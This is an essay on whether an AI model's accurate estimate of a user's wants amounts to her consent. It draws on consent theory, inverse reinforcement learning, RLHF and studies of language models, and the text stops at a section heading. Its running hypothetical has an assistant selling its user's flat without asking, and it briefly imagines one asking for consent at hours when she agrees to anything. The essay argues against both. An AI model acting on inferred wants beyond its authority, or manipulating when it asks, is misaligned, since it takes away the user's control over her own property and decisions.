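# Inferring what people want, and whether an AI can obtain valid consent to act on it

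## How does knowing what someone wants differ from having their consent?

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from evidence such as what they buy, search for and write, and how they answer questions. Online shops do it to choose what to show, and AI assistants do it to decide how to act for a user. Consent is permission that makes it acceptable for someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong the person giving it. People mostly permit what they want, so strong evidence that someone wants something can look like permission. Whether it ever is permission now matters in practice, because software can act on its own estimates by sending an email or signing a contract.

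Suppose Ana lives alone in a flat she owns, and her daughter lives in another city. Ana's AI assistant has access to her messages, searches and spending, and is technically able to instruct an estate agent and sign documents in her name. It estimates from this record that there is a 95 per cent chance she wants to sell the flat and move near her daughter. Assume the estimate is accurate, so that of a hundred people with records like Ana's, ninety-five do want to sell. If the assistant has not asked Ana, may it sell her flat?

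### What the estimate describes

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not she acts on it or mentions it. Economists call a preference revealed when an observer infers it from choices. For example, Ana has taken the train to her daughter's city nine times this year and saved a dozen property listings there, which suggests that she would prefer to live near her daughter. A stated preference is one that a person reports, in words or by rating and comparing options, as when Ana writes to a friend that she would be happier closer to her daughter. Machine-learning researchers usually represent what someone wants as a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Ana's might give 8 to living near her daughter and 5 to staying where she is. These numbers are a model of her preferences and need not exist in her head. A good model ranks the outcomes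 as she would.

All of this only describes what Ana wants. Even if the assistant got her ranking exactly right, the flat would still be hers, and everyone else would still have the same duty to leave it alone.

### What consent changes

Räty (2024), in *The Value of Uptake*, treats consent as a power to permit someone else's act by releasing them from a duty, owed to the person consenting, not to do it. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, begins with the everyday example of borrowing a mug. I may not take your mug because it is yours, but if you let me borrow it, I do not wrong you by doing so.

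Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, sets out how this power differs from its neighbours. A promise puts a duty on the person who makes it, whereas consent lifts a duty from the person who receives it. Consent is also about something, a particular act, and it removes only the objection that came from its absence. If Ana has promised her brother first refusal on the flat, her yes to the assistant does nothing about the brother. Nor does every act need consent. You need nobody's permission to water your own houseplants, in Keiser's example, and a sick child who must get to hospital can justify taking a car without the owner's leave. The flat, though, belongs to Ana and not to the assistant, and nothing about her situation is an emergency. (If software cannot bear duties, the firm that runs the assistant can, and the duty not to sell falls there.)

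### When a yes counts

Suppose the assistant does ask, and Ana says yes. Her consent may still be invalid. *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) defines valid consent as consent that releases someone from a duty. Medical ethics has the most developed account of when consent does this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (Eyal, 2025) gives the standard conditions, which are that the person has the capacity to decide, has the relevant information and chooses voluntarily.

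Whether a person has the capacity to consent depends on the decision. Lillehammer reports in *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case* that the test in the United Kingdom is whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. If Ana were heavily medicated after an operation, she might pass this test for the weekly shopping but fail it for the sale of her home. The party seeking consent can also cause a person to lose capacity. Dougherty describes a physician who gives a patient a sedative for anxiety. The drug makes the patient less concerned about risks, so the patient's subsequent consent to the physician's operation is invalid. An assistant that had learned at what hour of the night Ana agrees to anything, and asked her then, would be doing something similar.

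Dougherty describes a patient who signs for the removal of his prostate because nobody told him that it would leave him sterile. Dougherty argues that the physician cannot use the signature as a defence, because anyone who has a duty to help another person decide cannot rely on a choice that results from breaching that duty. So if Ana agrees because the assistant didn't tell her that the buyer wants her gone in three weeks, her agreement is no defence either. How much she must understand is less settled. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that a person must understand what she is authorising, and some philosophers also require her to understand the purposes, risks and alternatives. Others think that she need only understand a basic description, provided that the other party took reasonable steps to disclose the rest. Dougherty requires both disclosure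 and some understanding of the context, on separate grounds.

Inference can properly help an AI decide what to tell someone when asking for consent. One legal standard that Eyal describes requires disclosing whatever the particular patient would find pertinent, given her own and possibly odd priorities. A doctor with ten minutes can hardly meet that standard. A system that has read Ana's messages might know that she cares more about whether the new building allows dogs than about the agent's fee, and could mention the dog policy first when it asks for her consent.

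Consent must be voluntary, which rules out coercion. Eyal says that philosophers usually define coercion, roughly, as threatening to leave someone much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be, if she refuses. If the assistant's provider threatened to lock Ana out of her own files until she approved the sale, her approval would not be valid consent. A lack of good alternatives is a weaker objection. Ana may feel that she has no choice because she can no longer manage the stairs, but Eyal points out that a sick person can still consent to an unpleasant drug when the only alternative is death. Subtler pressures, such as when being asked changes what she wants, are harder to classify.

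Valid consent also has a scope, which is the set of acts it permits. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa, 2022) reviews a book on this topic. Lillehammer imagines letting a student take "some" of his books. Although "some" is consistent with "all" in formal logic, the student may not take them all. If Ana tells the assistant to find out what the flat would sell for, it may call an agent for a valuation but may not accept an offer, even a good one.

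Last, some consent can be taken back. Eyal notes that a patient who agreed to invasive treatment can usually stop it by changing her mind, while someone who has signed a contract to sell a car cannot cancel the sale that way. Ana, like the patient, can stop the assistant until it signs. After that she is in the car seller's position, because the buyer has a claim on the flat. If the assistant acts on an inference about what she wants, she may lose her chance to stop it before she knows she has one.

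None of these tests applies to a want. Ana can really want to sell because she wrongly believes her daughter has been hoping for it. The assistant's estimate of what she wants would then be correct, even though her preference rests on a mistake that a short conversation might clear up.

### Wanting without consenting, and consenting without wanting

People often want something without consenting to it. A Jehovah's Witness may want to live and still refuse the transfusion that would save him. Lillehammer also describes people who keep refusing consent to what they hope will happen, as a way of controlling someone else. More often, the person simply hasn't given permission. Lillehammer writes that if his students raid his bookshelf while he is at a conference, the fact that he might have lent them the books does not make the raid legitimate. Whether the consent someone would have given ever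 counts is a separate dispute, and he thinks it sometimes does. Ana might long to go and still withhold consent until she has told her neighbour of thirty years, or because she wants to choose the day herself.

It is just as common for people to consent to something they don't want. A man who finds it agonising to say no lends his car for the weekend and resents it the whole time. A patient who hates needles holds out her arm for one. Ana might agree to sell her home because of the stairs, even though she very much wants to keep it.

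An economist could object to this second group. If Ana agrees to the sale because of the stairs, then all things considered she does prefer it, and her consent matches her preference. That seems right about Ana, but it is less convincing about the man with the car. He preferred saying yes to an awkward silence, but his consent was about the car, and he did not prefer having it gone to having it in the driveway. The objection also does not affect the first group. Ana may prefer a sale to no sale without having given anyone the power to sell, since ranking outcomes does not include letting a particular party bring one of them about.

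### A state of mind, or something a person does?

Philosophers and legal theorists have disagreed for decades about what consent consists of. One camp holds that it is a state of mind. Heidi Hurd identifies consent with intending that the other person do the act, Larry Alexander with choosing to forgo one's moral objection to it, and Peter Westen with acquiescence. Their best-known argument is that consent matters because it lets people change by their own will what others owe them, and willing is mental. Räty objects that speaking or signing can express a person's will too. According to Räty, Kimberly Ferzan answers that consent respects autonomy best when the person can give it simply by choosing. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016), Alexander, Hurd and Westen accept that a promise takes effect only once the other party hears it, but deny that the same is true of consent.

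This account suits a machine that can only infer better than any other does, because it makes consent a fact about Ana for which there can be evidence even if she says nothing. But the assistant's 95 per cent is the probability of a different fact, that she wants to live near her daughter with the flat sold. Intending, waiving and acquiescing are attitudes towards someone's action, in this case the assistant's selling the flat. If it has never crossed Ana's mind that the assistant might do that, she has none of these attitudes towards it. The probability that she has consented could therefore be close to zero even though the probability that she wants the result is 95 per cent.

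The mental view also implies that someone can refuse, be ignored, and not be wronged. *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* discusses a case in which Sue wants Sam to have sex with her, communicates that she does not consent, and is delighted when he goes ahead. Alexander and colleagues hold that Sam may be culpable, perhaps even punishable for an attempted offence, but that he did not wrong Sue. By the same reasoning, if Ana tells the assistant not to sell while privately intending that it should, and it sells, nobody has wronged her. Many people will find that hard to accept, and it would make the force of a refusal depend on the machine's estimate of what the person privately intends.

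The rival view is that consent requires outward behaviour. Bolinger argues that the purpose of consent is to let people enter into dealings that would otherwise be too morally risky, and that it can do this only if the other party can tell whether permission has been given. She therefore holds that communicating consent is enough to give it, and she strictly limits which behaviour counts as communicating it. Others who hold the rival view also require a matching state of mind, or require that the other party receive the message. The behaviour can be slight. On one view that Eyal reports, a patient who sees the needle and silently stretches out her arm has consented to the blood draw.

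Ana's searches and train tickets are behaviour, as is the patient's holding out her arm to the nurse, but Ana addressed her searches to nobody and did not make them to release anyone from a duty. On this account, with a more accurate model the assistant would know more about Ana but would still not have her consent, even at 99.9 per cent accuracy.

Keiser thinks each camp is partly right, but that both are mistaken in looking for a single thing. On her account, someone can wrong Ana by acting against her will or by running an unjustified risk of doing so. Running that risk is wrong even if Ana turns out to be willing, just as it is wrong to blow up a building without checking whether it is empty. Ana's favourable state of mind removes the first wrong, and a signal of it removes the second by giving the other party evidence. Defenders of the mental view reply that a person who takes the risk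 when Ana is in fact willing is blameworthy but has not wronged her. Keiser answers that if you fire a partly loaded gun at someone's head, they can hold you to account whether or not a bullet was in the chamber, and that being answerable to a particular person is the usual mark of having wronged them.

Keiser's pluralism gives inference a definite role because it treats behaviour as only one source of evidence. For example, Mona and Lisa are long-term partners, and Mona wakes Lisa with a kiss when Lisa sleeps through her alarm. Lisa has signalled nothing that morning, but their history makes the risk of an unwelcome kiss so small that Mona needs no signal. Since Lisa does welcome the kiss, Mona does her no wrong. The same kiss between strangers would be wrong even if it happened to be welcome. Keiser also cautions that Lisa's past signals are not themselves consent to what happens today,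 since people and circumstances change. This matters for any system trained on old data.

For a pluralist, then, the assistant's 95 per cent is relevant to consent, and the question is whether a one-in-twenty chance of error is acceptable. Keiser gives no number. Räty remarks that what it takes to release someone from an obligation depends on the relationship, the risks and how stringent the obligation is, and for a home all of these weigh against the assistant. If it acted for a thousand people with records like Ana's, it would sell about fifty homes whose owners wanted to keep them. Keiser also holds that where an act risks a serious wrong, such as a violation of someone's body, people must find out more before they act rather than rely on the evidence they already have. The assistant can easily do so by asking Ana, which takes a minute. Pluralists and those who insist on communication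 disagree over small matters. Suppose the assistant reorders Ana's usual coffee when the tin runs low. A pluralist can treat that as equivalent to Mona's kiss, while someone who insists on communication has to find an earlier instruction that covers it or argue that buying coffee with Ana's money never needed her consent.

### Consent to the inference and consent to the sale

The assistant went through Ana's messages, searches and spending to work out what she wants, and it may go on to sell her flat. Each act needs its own permission. A patient who agrees to a scan has not agreed to an operation recommended because of the scan, and Ana could have accepted every data permission when she installed the assistant without agreeing to the sale of her property. She could also tell the assistant to sell the flat but forbid it to read her messages. If it read them without permission, it has wronged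 her even if it never acts on what it found.

Medicine distinguishes studying people from treating them, and usually has more demanding consent procedures for research. Eyal explains the standard reason: research aims at general knowledge and treatment at the patient's good, so research participants need more protection. He doubts that this reason always holds, since many researchers care about their participants and many clinicians are motivated by money. The distinction is hard to apply to Ana's assistant, because the same reading of her messages can both serve her and help the provider improve its product.

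Permission to study someone can be very broad. Since 2018, American federal regulations have let people who give blood in a medical trial authorise its use in any future trial, without being asked again each time. A donor who signs the broadest form has still not agreed to an operation. Similarly, Ana could give her assistant standing permission to infer anything it can from whatever it sees, but that would not authorise it to sell, even if it learned a great deal about her.

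## What can be learned about wants from watching behaviour?

Ana's assistant based its estimate mostly on her actions, such as taking trains and saving property listings. Economists have drawn inferences of this kind since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone, without claims about what goes on in the buyer's head. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she has revealed that she prefers tea. The theory requires only that her choices be consistent, so she should not buy the coffee next week if the tea is still within her budget.

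Real shoppers are less consistent than that, and often choose differently when they face the same options twice. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden gave economists a way to estimate preferences from choices that look partly random. In 1987 John Rust extended the method to decisions that unfold over time, where what someone does today changes what she can do tomorrow. Machine-learning researchers reached the same problem through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does with a reward function. That function is easy to write for chess, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but much harder to write for cleaning a table. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine estimates the reward function by watching someone who can already do the task. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026),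 Rawat and Rust compare the two traditions and find that they have converged on similar mathematics.

Copying a person's past behaviour without inferring what they want is little use in a new situation. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data are a poor guide to how Danes would behave under a low tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used Danish drivers' choices under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what the same drivers would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Similarly, Ana's assistant could predict her next train ticket from the last nine, but if she has never sold a home, it has no pattern to copy and needs to estimate her preferences.

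### How the inference works

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm needs a record of the situations a person was in, the actions open to her and the ones she took, along with a model of what each action leads to. The designer then chooses a planner, the process that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. The simplest planner always takes the action that brings the most reward. The algorithm tries a reward function, computes what someone with those rewards and that planner would have done, and adjusts the rewards until the result matches the record as closely as possible.

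Since a lot of behaviour is rewarded later, the planner has to add up rewards over time. It usually multiplies each reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9 a month, a reward of 10 that arrives in two months counts as 8.1 today. Including later rewards helps explain Ana's train journeys, which cost her money and give her a sore back. An algorithm that considered only immediate rewards would have to infer that she enjoys sitting on trains, while one that looks ahead can infer that the reward is being with her daughter when she arrives.

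The largest published use of this method that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, which describes how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The method suits route choice because most travellers know where they are going and have driven similar roads before, so assuming they choose competently is nearly right. That assumption fits home sales less well, because people sell a home only a few times in their lives, often with poor information and sometimes while grieving.

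### The noisy-choice model

Even competent drivers take wrong turnings, so researchers rarely assume that people always pick the best option. The standard model makes better options more likely without making them certain:

P(a) is proportional to exp(βR(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, R(a) is the reward she gets from it, and β (beta) sets how reliably she picks what is best for her. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she takes the better option almost every time. When actions have later consequences, the total discounted reward that follows from an action takes the place of R(a). With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

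P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

where the gap is R(A) − R(B).

Suppose that over 100 evenings Ana spends 73 on the phone to her daughter (A) and 27 with her neighbour (B). With β set to 1, the algorithm searches for the gap that best explains this record. A gap of 0 implies a 50 per cent chance that she phones her daughter on any evening, a gap of 1 implies 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 implies 88 per cent. The algorithm chooses 1, because Ana's record is about 59,000 times more probable with a gap of 1 than with a gap of 0, and about 4,300 times more probable than with a gap of 2.

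That answer depends on having set β to 1. The record fixes only the product of β and the gap, and many pairs have the same product:

| β | Gap, R(A) − R(B) | Predicted share of A | What Ana is like on this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | Prefers phoning her daughter, and chooses fairly reliably |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | Prefers it twice as strongly, and chooses half as reliably |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | Prefers her neighbour, and tends to choose what she likes less |

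Confusing the top two rows does little harm if β is the same for everything Ana does, since doubling every reward doesn't change their order. The confusion matters more if she is careful with money but careless about how she spends her evenings, because a strong preference she acts on carelessly then looks the same as a weak one she acts on carefully.

The bottom row reverses what Ana wants, and researchers exclude it by definition. For example, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) allows only values of β above zero. This rule is sensible, but it can't be derived from the record of Ana's evenings, which fits all three rows equally well.

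The formula also doesn't explain what happened on the other 27 evenings. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' version, the person picks her best option every time, and her choices look random only because she knows things that the observer does not. Ana may have known, for example, that the neighbour had had bad news. In machine learning, the way she chooses is itself random, and researchers often describe this randomness as noise around the rational choice. The two accounts produce the same probabilities, but an assistant should remind Ana to ring her daughter if the 27 evenings were lapses and leave her alone if she had good reasons.

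### Why the same behaviour fits opposite wants

The negative β is one case of a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn about someone's wants without assuming anything about how rational she is. They suppose that the observer already knows her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation she could be in, and only has to split that policy into a reward function and a planner that together produce it.

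"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function fits any policy if the observer may choose the planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores its rewards and always outputs Ana's actual behaviour. This planner fits her behaviour perfectly whether she wants to live near her daughter or on an oil rig.

Three very different explanations fit the train tickets Ana buys. In the first, she wants to be near her daughter and pursues this sensibly. In the second, she wants to be as far from her daughter as possible but reliably picks the worst means to that end. Her rewards are the reverse of those in the first explanation, and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward instead of the highest. The two reversals cancel, so she buys the same tickets. In the third, she wants nothing. Every outcome has a reward of zero, and the planner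 is just a list of what she does.

More observation can settle many other doubts about what Ana wants. If the assistant cannot tell whether she goes for her daughter or for the sea air, it can wait and see what she does if her daughter moves inland. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that watching a perfect planner in a wide enough range of environments would remove that kind of ambiguity. It would not separate the three readings above, because each of them reproduces Ana's entire policy, which covers what she would do in any situation and even what she would say if asked. The observer is assumed to know that policy already, so it would learn nothing more by watching her.

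The practical loss could be large. Researchers measure it as regret, the reward a plan loses compared with the best available plan. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any plan the assistant follows, there is a reward function compatible with Ana's behaviour under which that plan has at least half the greatest possible regret.

This also affects the assistant's 95 per cent estimate. A company could show that its system predicts acceptances by checking that ninety-five in a hundred people with records like Ana's accept a fair offer. But to count each acceptance as a sign that the person wanted to sell, it must also assume that people generally accept offers they want and refuse those they don't. That assumption is usually reasonable, but less so for people who agree to things because they can't bear to refuse.

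The same problem comes up in more believable cases than Ana trying to get away from her daughter and failing every time. Suppose she has rung an estate agent three times and hung up each time before anyone answered. She may want to sell and keep losing her nerve, or she may want to stay and reach for the phone when she is low. A helpful assistant would make the call for her if hanging up was the mistake, and do nothing if ringing was. Economists who infer preferences from choices face this problem whenever someone fails at something she could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the economists' assumption of rational choice is often good enough, but point out that failing to reach a goal does not show that the person wanted to fail.

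### Why simplicity does not rescue the inference

When theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's other main result is that this preference does not rule out an Ana who dreads her daughter and always errs, even though she sounds contrived.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Any planner and reward function that fit Ana must together generate her behaviour, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Some absurd pairs take only a few extra lines of code beyond this, which puts them among the simplest explanations. One pairs a planner that lists her actions with a reward of zero for everything. Another pairs a planner that chooses whatever gives the largest immediate reward with a reward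 of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else. This second pair implies that Ana has never made a mistake, and that when she missed a train she wanted to miss it.

Reversing a sensible explanation also takes little extra code. Suppose a program contains the best possible account of Ana, including her love for her daughter, her bad back and her habit of putting things off. Adding one minus sign to the rewards and another to the planner barely lengthens the program and leaves its predictions of her behaviour unchanged, but the rewards now represent the opposite of everything she wants. A rule that favours short programs would therefore treat the two accounts as about equally likely.

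Both results hold only for programming languages in which operations such as negation are short to write, since someone could always invent a language that encodes the right answer as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, and they offer arguments for this. One is that a sensible account must include a great deal of detail about a person's errors. Experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants would have to say how large this effect is for her. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that people disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and within them, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. If so, the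 sensible account contains information that is not in the behaviour. The conjecture seems plausible, but the result about minus signs does not depend on it and is the bigger problem for inferring wants from behaviour.

The observer therefore needs a normative assumption about which behaviour counts as error and which expresses a want. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this need to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without adding a premise. Requiring β to be positive is one such premise. It rules out the bottom row of the table, where Ana prefers her neighbour, but leaves open whether Ana's mistake was ringing the estate agent or hanging up. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a fairly small set of these assumptions, combined with enough data, would settle most of the remaining questions.

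### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, designers make their normative assumptions when they choose a planner. No planner describes a real person exactly, so designers need to know how inaccurate a planner can be before the wants inferred with it become useless.

How people value future rewards is a good test of what behaviour reveals about wants. Exponential discounting uses a constant discount factor, so each extra month of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt) and k varies from person to person. This weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Someone who discounts this way can change her mind just because time has passed.

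Skalse and Abate illustrate this with the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. With k equal to 1, a reward counts in full now, half as much one step later and a third as much two steps later. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home. People with this same reward function can behave differently depending on how they plan. A resolute person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A naive one joins, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees that she wouldn't exercise, so she never joins.

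If a woman pays for a gym that she never uses, an observer who doesn't know that she is naive might wrongly conclude that she likes owning memberships. But Skalse and Abate prove that even an observer who knows exactly how she plans and discounts, and has unlimited data, cannot in general learn enough about her rewards to work out the best plan under exponential discounting. In almost any environment, some other reward function would produce the same behaviour but make a different plan best. This matters because an assistant would probably try to plan for her more consistently than she plans for herself.

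Suppose Ana discounts as in the gym example, so that a reward next month counts for half. Moving might bring her a reward of 4 at once or 8 next month, and either is worth 4 to her now. Staying is worth 6 at once, so she stays in both cases. An assistant that counted next month in full would tell her to stay in the first case, since 6 is more than 4, and to move in the second, since 8 is more than 6. Its advice therefore depends on when the reward arrives, which it cannot infer from her choices.

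The theorem assumes that the observer has the right planner. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when the planner is nearly right. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank every possible policy in the same order and 0.5 means that they are close to unrelated. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one, nobody can guarantee that the inferred rewards are within 0.5 of the true ones. The same holds if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions affect the world. For the noisy-choice model, small errors in the record of behaviour rule out any guarantee below the maximum distance of 1. A wrong value of β does no harm on this measure, as long as it is positive.

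A tiny error in a discount factor can matter a lot because large rewards can cancel each other out under the assumed factor. If the assistant assumes that next month counts for exactly 0.5 as much as today, a reward of 1,000 today followed by −2,000 next month adds up to zero, so it cannot tell whether Ana's reward function contains such a pair. If her real factor is 0.51, the pair adds up to −20, which would outweigh the 4s and 6s in the example above.

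These worst cases show that nobody can guarantee accurate results, but they don't show that results are usually inaccurate. Few people's lives contain a hidden reward of 1,000 followed by a hidden reward of −2,000, and a designer could exclude reward functions of that kind. Skalse and Abate suggest doing this, but warn that the designer must not exclude the true reward function by accident. They add that a looser measure of distance, or a definition that used probabilities, might give more favourable results. The Google Maps result also suggests that inference can work well in ordinary cases. Still, someone who plans to sell a person's home based on an inference needs a guarantee more than someone who recommends a route.

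Designers can also be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that this error is sometimes catastrophic. Suppose a ground-floor flat that would have solved Ana's problem with the stairs came up in her own street, but nobody told her. An assistant that thinks she saw it and passed it over will conclude that she wants to leave the area. Designers may also not know what she believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much uncertainty an AI agent's behaviour leaves about its whole model of the world, including its rewards. People also learn as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to allow for human error assume that a person's policy stays fixed. If Ana took her first few trips to find out whether she could stand the city, an algorithm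 that assumes she already knew on all nine will misread the early ones.

Any of these mistakes can occur without producing an error message. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when behaviour does not come from the assumed model, the fitted reward is still well defined, though it may not be the person's own.

Researchers can reduce the problem by estimating a person's errors along with her preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for AI agents that play strategic games in assigned personas. Estimating both together predicted new choices better than assuming that the agents planned perfectly. Preferences measured in simple tests did not consistently explain how the same agents behaved in the games. Better prediction does not overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's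 result, because reversing the signs of both the fitted planner and the reward function leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers have to rule out the reversed pair themselves, by deciding which kinds of error are possible.

### Could a machine learn how people read one another?

People manage to understand each other even though wants are hard to infer from behaviour. They can tell that a friend is angry, or that a man who has been drinking is about to do something he will regret, and other people mostly agree with them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people do this using shared normative assumptions, which they did not get from observation alone. A machine might therefore learn those assumptions from people and apply them to Ana.

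Armstrong defends this idea in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, an online post in which he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He imagines Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want Bob and expect to lose to him. Armstrong accepts that any human observer would be satisfied by seeing how she responds when Bob flirts, or what she tells her closest friends. He says this works because human observers already assume that someone in love flirts back and confides in friends. An Alice who wanted Bob but behaved in every situation like someone who wanted money is logically possible, though she would not be recognisably human.

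A commenter on the post objects that the assumptions are as hard to extract as the wants. To learn how people judge one another, a machine must watch them judge and then decide which judgements express their real standards and which are slips, which is the original problem again. Armstrong concedes that extracting the assumptions is no easier, but denies that either task is impossible. He thinks the effort is worthwhile because assumptions learned once would work for everyone, whereas learning one person's values reveals nobody else's. He also proposes looking at how people represent their situations in their own heads, which goes beyond watching behaviour.

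The same commenter also worries that people can misread each other. He would reject any AI that concluded what someone values merely because his own current view of that person implied it, since he might have bad information or muddled ideas. So even if a machine could learn to read Ana as well as her friends do, it could still be wrong about her if her friends are wrong.

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on both points. In one experiment, language models were given 47 cases from an earlier psychology study. In each case, a person picks one of several sets of objects, and the task is to infer what the person likes. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it drew almost the same conclusions as human participants, with a correlation of 0.97, although nobody had written down the human assumptions for it.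 This supports Armstrong's optimism, because on this task at least, a machine had learned to interpret choices much as people do.

In the other experiment, Liu and colleagues asked models to predict the choices that human participants had made in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. GPT-4o, again reasoning step by step, predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher average payoff. Its predictions correlated with that rule at 0.94, while people's real choices correlated with it at 0.48. The correlation between its predictions and the real choices was about 0.61. When the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to the humans' choices than its predictions for humans had been.

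Earlier psychological research had found that people also overestimate how rational others are when interpreting their behaviour. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models share this expectation. The reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is therefore half right, because a machine can learn people's shared assumptions but will learn their mistakes too. If Ana's friends tend to see a plan behind every property listing she saves, a model that has learned from people like them will probably infer one too, even if she only looks at flats when she can't sleep.

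In the gambling experiment, "rational" means only maximising average payoff. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 60 per cent chance of $10 gives up a dollar on average, but she may simply dislike risk and have made no mistake. The 0.48 shows that people do not maximise average payoff, but their choices alone do not show whether they should. Either way, the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 is a failure of prediction. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025) reports a more recent study in which AI systems also overestimated how strategically people think, though a brief newspaper item is weak evidence.

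More recent work uses language models to infer goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a model a list of possible goals and a few observed moves in a world of toy blocks. After seeing an agent put block A on S and then C on A, the model favours the goal that contains that stack. In another case, it sees only one uninformative move and correctly rates all the goals as equally likely. This task is much easier than Ana's case because the model is given the candidate goals, and none of them is to avoid the stack the agent is building.

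With a real person, the model has to supply the candidate goals itself, and it may not think of the ones she would. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a task where participants chose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either settled on one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. The experiment did not directly measure how well models infer other people's goals, but it suggests that an assistant should not fill the gaps in Ana's record with what it would choose in her place.

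*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) relies less on watching behaviour. Its method lists goals the person might have in ordinary language, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities as the person talks. An assistant using this method could list both "wants to live near her daughter" and "likes looking at flats when she can't sleep" for Ana, then find out which was true by talking to her.

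## What do people's statements and ratings add?

People can state preferences about options they have never had, and they can give reasons. Ana's train tickets can't show whether she would prefer a small flat in her daughter's street or a larger one by the sea, but her assistant could ask her. But people do not always do what they say they prefer. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, traces research on this gap back to the 1930s and notes that circumstances can stop people from acting on what they value. If Ana says she wants to move and then does nothing for a year, either her words or her inaction could be the better guide to what she wants. Taking her at her word also requires the normative assumption that she usually knows what she wants and says so.

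AI developers collect stated preferences on a large scale, often from paid raters and not from the people their systems will serve.

### How a rating reaches the AI

The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict how a text continues, which does not by itself make it helpful or safe. Developers then ask many raters to compare pairs of answers to many requests and choose the better answer in each pair. Next they fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers, so that its scores predict the raters' choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

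Fitting the scores requires a rule that links them to choices. The usual one is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so this is the two-option noisy-choice formula with β set to 1. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper, and also use it to rank sports teams from their results. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which applies a version of the model to judgements about mental healthcare, notes that Bradley–Terry underlies the best-known methods of training language models on preferences.

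Suppose Ana types "I'm thinking of selling my flat", and the language model drafts two replies. Reply A lists the steps in a sale, and reply B asks what she would miss. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the replies' scores is about 1, as it was for Ana's evenings. More generally, if k of the 100 choose A, the gap is ln(k/(100 − k)). The comparisons determine only this gap, so adding 50 to both scores would fit the raters' choices equally well.

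### What an even split hides

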